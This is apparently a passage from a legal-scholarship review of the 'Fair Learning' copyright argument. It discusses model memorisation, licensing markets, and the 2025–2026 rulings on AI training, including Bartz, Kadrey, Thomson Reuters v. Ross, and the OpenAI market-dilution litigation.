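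Estimates of how much a model memorizes range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model, the text and the method. Meta cited a study that found a rate of about 1% for one model, but that model's training set contained more than 200 million documents. For many books, researchers who repeat a prompt get one exact run of fifty tokens among hundreds of outputs that don't match. Lemley and Cooper add that later work found many of those outputs to be nearly verbatim, so the earlier counts were too low. However, commercial chatbots often have filters that can stop users from getting text the underlying model has memorized.

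These results matter for fair learning because Lemley and Casey justified copying as a way to reach the parts of a work that copyright doesn't protect, and a model that can recite a novel has kept protected expression too. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that memorization is rare and unintended, "a bug, not a feature". Since the rule depends on the developer's purpose, accidental memorization might not change whether the original copying was fair. But wanting a model to learn English doesn't explain why a company should be free to distribute one from which people can extract a whole book. Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom the Office quotes, explain that memorization happens because training pushes a model's output closer to its examples, and nothing in the process confines the resulting patterns to an abstract level.

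Lemley and Cooper ask whether the model itself is a copy. If it is, the developer may infringe by creating it, and so may anyone who downloads it, even if nobody asks it for the book. Fair use might still excuse them. If the weights hold only information from which the system assembles the text on request, the output may infringe but the model probably does not. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to treat a model as containing a copy only when the work is straightforward to extract, a result they find unsatisfying as policy. On present evidence, Llama 3.1 70B would then contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. By 2026 Lemley was thus working with a test that depends on the individual work, whereas the 2021 article sorted systems by what their developers wanted.

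### Fair learning as a test of design

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), most of them computer scientists, gave Lemley and Casey's phrase a technical meaning in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*. They define fair learning as "a training regime that does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data". Under their approach, a court would examine each design decision, such as which texts to include or repeat, and ask whether it made the model memorize more. Developers would have to supply the evidence because they have the data and the expertise.

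Wei and colleagues tested this on Pythia, an open-source language model trained on the Pile. The Pile combines 22 datasets, and its compilers repeated those they thought best, so the model saw Wikipedia articles up to three times. The compilers also held back some documents at random for testing. This made a natural experiment, because the training documents and held-out documents differed systematically only in whether the model had trained on them. The researchers compared up to 1,000 documents from each dataset on four measures, including whether the model could complete the next ten tokens exactly after seeing forty. They found little difference between the two groups, and concluded that a small amount of repetition had almost no effect on how well Pythia memorized a document.

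They also estimated what would happen if the compilers had left out a whole dataset. Retraining the model 22 times would have cost too much, so they fitted a line relating the model's average error on each dataset to the number of similar passages elsewhere in the Pile, and used it to predict the effect of each removal. The predicted error hardly changed for most datasets, but it did for FreeLaw and PubMed Central, collections of legal and biomedical texts with little similar text elsewhere in the Pile. As the researchers say, this evidence is much weaker because it rests on a correlation across 22 data points.

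The test is more practical than asking what a developer wanted, but it protects different systems. Lemley and Casey had doubts about a program that writes Taylor Swift songs, but it would pass if it memorized none of them. Their model case, a road-sign detector, might fail if it happened to memorize photographs. The measurements also count all memorized text, including bare facts, and courts would still have to decide how much memorization to allow.

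### Whether developers can get licences

The article's claim that bulk licensing was impractical has held up less well than most of its other claims. The Associated Press agreed in July 2023 to let OpenAI train on part of its news archive. The stock-photo company Shutterstock made $104 million from AI licensing that year. By August 2024 the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million from such deals, and Condé Nast had signed with OpenAI. The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses works for many publishers at once, had added a collective licence for companies' internal use of AI. Some developers have trained systems entirely on licensed or public-domain works.

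Samuelson, Sag and Sprigman replied in their comments to the Copyright Office that such deals are feasible only where a few owners control most of the rights, and that elsewhere the cost of negotiating is likely to be high. Meta gave the example of online reviews and other casual writing, whose authors it could not find or bargain with individually. The U.S. Copyright Office largely accepts both sides. It finds that markets exist or are likely to develop for stock photographs, national news, and the catalogues of major record companies and film studios, but says it is unclear whether they will emerge for all kinds of work at the scale that all kinds of model need. It thinks the fourth factor will count against a developer who trains without a licence when one is available, but that there is no market to harm if the obstacles to licensing prove insurmountable.

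The existing deals are also hard to interpret. The Office acknowledges that some companies may have paid to avoid legal uncertainty, or to get material they could not otherwise obtain. A company that buys access to a private archive hasn't conceded that it needs permission to train on works it already has. Other companies may have declined to pay because they were counting on fair use. The circularity that Lemley and Casey complained of therefore remains, though a market with real buyers is harder to dismiss than a hypothetical one.

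The Copyright Office recommended that the government leave the licensing market alone for now. If that market fails for particular kinds of work, the Office would consider extended collective licensing, in which an authorised organisation licenses a whole sector while individual owners remain free to make their own deals. This would address the concern in "Fair Learning" that a right to refuse would stop training without getting anyone paid. The works easiest to license now are mostly professional journalism, music, film and photography, and developers also have the most reason to want the expression in these works. Fair learning is therefore easiest to defend for reviews, posts and snapshots that nobody has found a way to license.

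## Citations in litigation and the rulings of 2025 and 2026

Most of the people suing AI companies own the kinds of works that developers can license, such as books, news and music. Their suits gave lawyers a reason to cite "Fair Learning" and allowed judges to decide whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, as the paper argues.

### Who cited the article

In 2023 Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. In March 2025, Sag, Said and colleagues argued for fair use in the *Amicus Brief of Intellectual Property Law Professors*, a filing by people who were not parties to the case. On the last page of their argument, they quote Lemley and Casey's warning that small, patchy collections of licensed works "will lead to worse decisions by ML systems", alongside Levendowski's work on bias.

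The quotation gives one of the supporting reasons in "Fair Learning", not its rule. The professors base their own case for fair use on Sag's theory of non-expressive use and the precedents on intermediate copying, so it doesn't depend on which parts of the books Meta wanted. The quotation also fits awkwardly with the rest of the brief, especially the opening pages, where the professors explain that fair use serves the public by widening access to knowledge, not by "improving life in general". A car that brakes more reliably improves life but doesn't widen access to knowledge.

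Ten other professors answered eleven days later in the *Amicus Brief of Copyright Law Professors* (Atkinson, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). They do not cite "Fair Learning", though they do cite Atkinson's article "Unfair Learning". Like the Copyright Office, they deny that learning is enough to make copying fair. They add that books are meant to teach their readers, so Meta used the books for their original purpose.

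Atkinson and colleagues propose a way to distinguish language models from Google Books and Turnitin. Those tools would work the same way on random strings of letters, whereas developers filter gibberish out of a training set because they need real writing. But a road-sign detector would also learn nothing from random pixels, and that doesn't show that it uses a photographer's artistry. Atkinson and colleagues argue more persuasively that Meta went beyond books whose copyright had expired because it wanted a model that writes as people write now.

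Lemley was one of Meta's lawyers in the case until January 2025. He then dropped Meta as a client in protest at the direction Mark Zuckerberg was taking the company, but said he still thought it was right about copyright. He had also represented Stability AI. The article came out before either lawsuit began, so his work for these clients doesn't explain its argument, but it is a reason for some caution about his more confident later statements.

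The article has had modest influence elsewhere. The Copyright Office cited it to disagree with it, and the casebook *AI and the Law: A Problem Based Approach* includes it as a reading on training data. The *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), filed in the litigation against OpenAI, cites the study of memorized books that Lemley co-wrote, but not "Fair Learning". Judges who reach Lemley and Casey's conclusions may not have relied on the article, since *Sega*, the Google Books decision and Sag's earlier work contain much of the same reasoning.

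### Two Supreme Court decisions

The Supreme Court decided *Google v. Oracle* in April 2021, a month after the article appeared. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming language so that programmers could use their existing skills to write for Android phones. The Court held that the copying was fair use, and that it was transformative because it gave programmers a new and creative tool. It also noted that Google had not copied the lines "because of their creativity, their beauty". That reasoning is close to Lemley and Casey's test of purpose, and even closer to their "fair functioning".

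*Warhol*, decided two years later, made fair use harder to establish. Adding new meaning to a work no longer makes a use transformative by itself, and a commercial copier whose purpose is much the same as the original's needs some other justification. A policy memo from the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues that *Warhol* significantly undermines the fair use cases AI companies rely on. That seems too strong for the search engine cases, because an index and a novel still have different purposes, but the argument has more force against a system that writes novels.

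In *Kadrey*, the professors who supported fair use relied on *Google v. Oracle*, and their opponents relied on *Warhol*. The presumption in "Fair Learning" fits *Google* better because it concerns what the developer wanted to take from a work, while *Warhol* emphasizes what the developer then did with it.

### Two rulings on language models

Two judges of the same federal court in California ruled on language models in the last week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models was fair use. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) reports that he found the training exceedingly transformative.

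The authors suing Anthropic had argued that it wanted their books for the quality of the writing. Alsup thought this made no difference if Claude did not give users copies of the books. He reasoned that a person may read the modern classics for their style and then write in a blend of their styles. He compared the authors' worry about competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well. Alsup was more generous to developers than Lemley and Casey, who had called fair use a close question for systems that learn from expression.

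Alsup was less favorable to Anthropic on how it had acquired the books. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, which he allowed, but it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them as a permanent library. PYMNTS's *In Win for AI Companies, Court Finds AI Training Is Fair Use* (2025) calls the result a split decision because Alsup approved training on lawfully acquired copies but did not excuse the pirated collection. The ruling is consistent with Lemley and Casey's caveat that developers may still have to buy a copy.

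Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, which is four times the usual statutory minimum. At the maximum of $150,000 a book, damages would have been about $75 billion. Lemley and Casey were right that statutory damages could threaten even a rich developer, although the threat here came from how Anthropic got the books, not from training on them.

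Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey* two days after Alsup's decision, and also found the training highly transformative. He described its purpose as training "innovative tools that can be used to generate diverse text" (quoted in Lee 2025). Meta had argued that it used only the books' functional elements, such as statistical relationships between words. Chhabria, like the Copyright Office, treated the choice and order of words as expression. He therefore rejected the premise on which applying fair learning to language models depends, but still found that the first factor favoured Meta because the tool was new and useful.

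Meta had also taken its copies from pirate sites. Unlike Alsup, Chhabria judged the downloading together with the training it was done for. Sag and colleagues had urged a similar approach, pointing out that the Ninth Circuit once approved Google's image thumbnails even though Google had made some of them from pirated pictures.

Both judges agreed with Lemley and Casey that authors could not count the licence fees Meta or Anthropic might have paid for training as market harm. Chhabria rejected the authors' argument as circular. But he stressed that Meta had won because these authors made the wrong arguments and had too little evidence. He expected training without permission to be unlawful in many cases because of market dilution, a kind of market harm these authors had barely tried to prove. Market dilution is now central to the litigation.

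### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Lemley and Casey expected systems that recognise and sort things to fare better in court than systems that write, but so far the reverse has happened. Ross Intelligence, the developer that lost, made a legal search engine that generated no text of its own.

Ross's program took a user's legal question and returned relevant passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns. To train it, Ross needed examples of questions matched with good answers. Thomson Reuters's legal database, Westlaw, had similar pairs in its headnotes, which are short summaries of an opinion's points of law, each linked to the relevant passage. Ross had asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters had refused because Ross was a competitor.

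In her opinion for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc.*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) says that Ross next hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo set out a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based thousands of the questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then trained its program on the memos.

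In February 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, held that Ross's copying was not fair use, though he had earlier thought it might be. He confined the intermediate copying cases to software. He also held, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported, that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough" under the fourth factor. Lemley and Casey had called this argument from lost fees circular. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, complained that Bibas had barely engaged with the precedents, but thought the finding of market harm might be reasonable on these facts because Ross had set out to replace Westlaw.

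The Third Circuit affirmed the decision on 29 September 2026, in the first ruling by a US appeals court on AI training. It held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's reasoning factor by factor. Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find the law, and Ross used them to build a tool for the same purpose, so the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". It distinguished *Sega* and *Google v. Oracle* because the copying in those cases was necessary. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," it wrote. Ross could have written its questions from the opinions themselves, but used headnotes because they saved time.

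Lemley and Casey would first consider what Ross wanted from the headnotes. It wanted questions that matched particular passages, and any clear question on the same point of law would have worked. That suggests Ross had no interest in the editors' wording, which its customers never saw, so the presumption of fair learning would favour it. The Third Circuit counted the same fact against Ross, reasoning that it did not need to copy the headnotes if other questions would have worked. The article's rule does not require copying to be necessary, so the decision contradicts it on the first factor.

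Thomson Reuters can reply, within the article's terms, that part of an editor's creativity lies in deciding which points in an opinion matter and which passage best supports each one. If Ross used headnotes because its contractors trusted those choices, Ross wanted something copyright may protect.

The outcome fits the article better than the reasoning does. Lemley and Casey make an exception for a use that directly interferes with the owner's core market, and Ross advertised against Westlaw, charged similar prices and won over some of its customers. But Ross gave those customers passages from public judicial opinions and no headnotes. Accolade also went on to compete with Sega, and the Ninth Circuit did not count that against its fair use defense.

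The exception for copying a competitor's training set fits more closely in some ways. Thomson Reuters had used headnotes to train its own AI search function, and Ross had only one owner to deal with. However, Ross copied a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, and the exception covers copying the whole collection. Lemley and Casey could accept the result in *Ross* only by reading one of these exceptions broadly.

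Both sides in the generative AI cases have drawn conclusions from the decision. Kevin Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, presents it as a warning in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court on fair use and on merger, the doctrine that would leave many headnotes without copyright if a point of law can be stated briefly in only a few ways. The court described the dispute as an ordinary copyright case and pointed out that Ross's system was not generative. *Ross* will be harder to distinguish for a company that trains a news summariser on newspapers than for one that trains a general model on novels and can say that its product does far more than a novel does.

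Another recent Third Circuit decision, *ASTM v. UpCodes* (April 2026), bears on the article's claim that anyone should be free to copy standards that governments have adopted as law, except to sell them. The D.C. Circuit had held in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit, made fair use of such standards when it posted them online. *UpCodes* raised the harder question of commercial use, because UpCodes publishes building codes as a business. The trial court had refused to stop the company because it found that fair use was likely. Even after the appeal, MLex's *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* described the line between protected editorial work and public law as unsettled.

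### Market dilution and the OpenAI litigation

A plaintiff who relies on market dilution argues that a flood of AI output will harm the market for the works used in training, even if none of the output infringes. The Copyright Office endorsed the theory in May 2025, and *Kadrey* was the first court decision to do so. According to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), Chhabria repeatedly asked about such a flood at the hearing. He thought famous writers would probably keep their readers but the next Agatha Christie might never be noticed. Lemley and Casey made much the same point in a footnote about lesser-known musicians.

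Chhabria also rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, reasoning that a single user of a language model can produce countless competing books, which no child can do. Harm from this competition is hard for authors to prove, because they would have to show both that AI books are taking sales from books like theirs and that training on copyrighted books is to blame. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might also produce many competing books.

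The replies came in several cases. In a suit over MosaicML's language models, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026) argued that copyright exists to prevent infringement, not creative competition. The trade groups' *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026) made a similar argument in support of Anthropic, calling dilution a misreading of fair use and contrasting progress with protectionism. But most of the debate has been in New York, where a federal court is hearing the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft.

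The plaintiffs there include the *New York Times*, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, and authors such as George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) counts 56 amicus briefs, 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. At least 44 of them discuss market dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned of lost revenue and visibility. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who had predicted that better models would make writers of genre fiction worry about being replaced on Amazon.

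Authors Alliance, for which Kang writes, answered that dilution is "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation gave the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels. If readers choose other romances that were written with AI but not copied from hers, copyright gives her no right to keep them off the market. That is true, but it doesn't address the copying done for training, which is the step in dispute. A rival who photocopied Quinn's novels to learn how to write romances would still have to justify the photocopies, and under the fourth factor a court would consider how that use affects her market.

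Sag and colleagues had a better answer in *Kadrey*. They cited the copyright scholar Molly Van Houweling for the principle that market harm should not count if it comes from the unprotected parts of a work. For example, a new telephone directory may ruin an old one by arranging the same numbers more usefully, but the old publisher has no claim. Similarly, if a model learns only what romances have in common, the harm to Quinn comes from something she doesn't own. This answer relies on Lemley and Casey's distinction between the protected and unprotected parts of a work. Chhabria's finding that Llama's training did depend on expression weakens it.

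In the OpenAI case, Sag separately objected that copyright gives rights to individual owners, while dilution is a speculative harm to authors as a group. It is hard to see how one novelist could show that copying her book, out of millions, reduced her sales. Sag accepts that some indirect substitution may count against a developer. Alsup treated the way the developer acquired the works as a separate use, but Sag thinks a court should instead consider under the fourth factor whether the developer had lawful access to them.

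Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the case, had not ruled on fair use when Kang wrote on 20 November 2026. The California rulings and *Ross* do not bind him, but Second Circuit decisions do. OpenAI can rely on that court's Google Books decision, while the publishers can rely on *Texaco* and *TVEyes*, in which the court counted lost licence fees against the copier.
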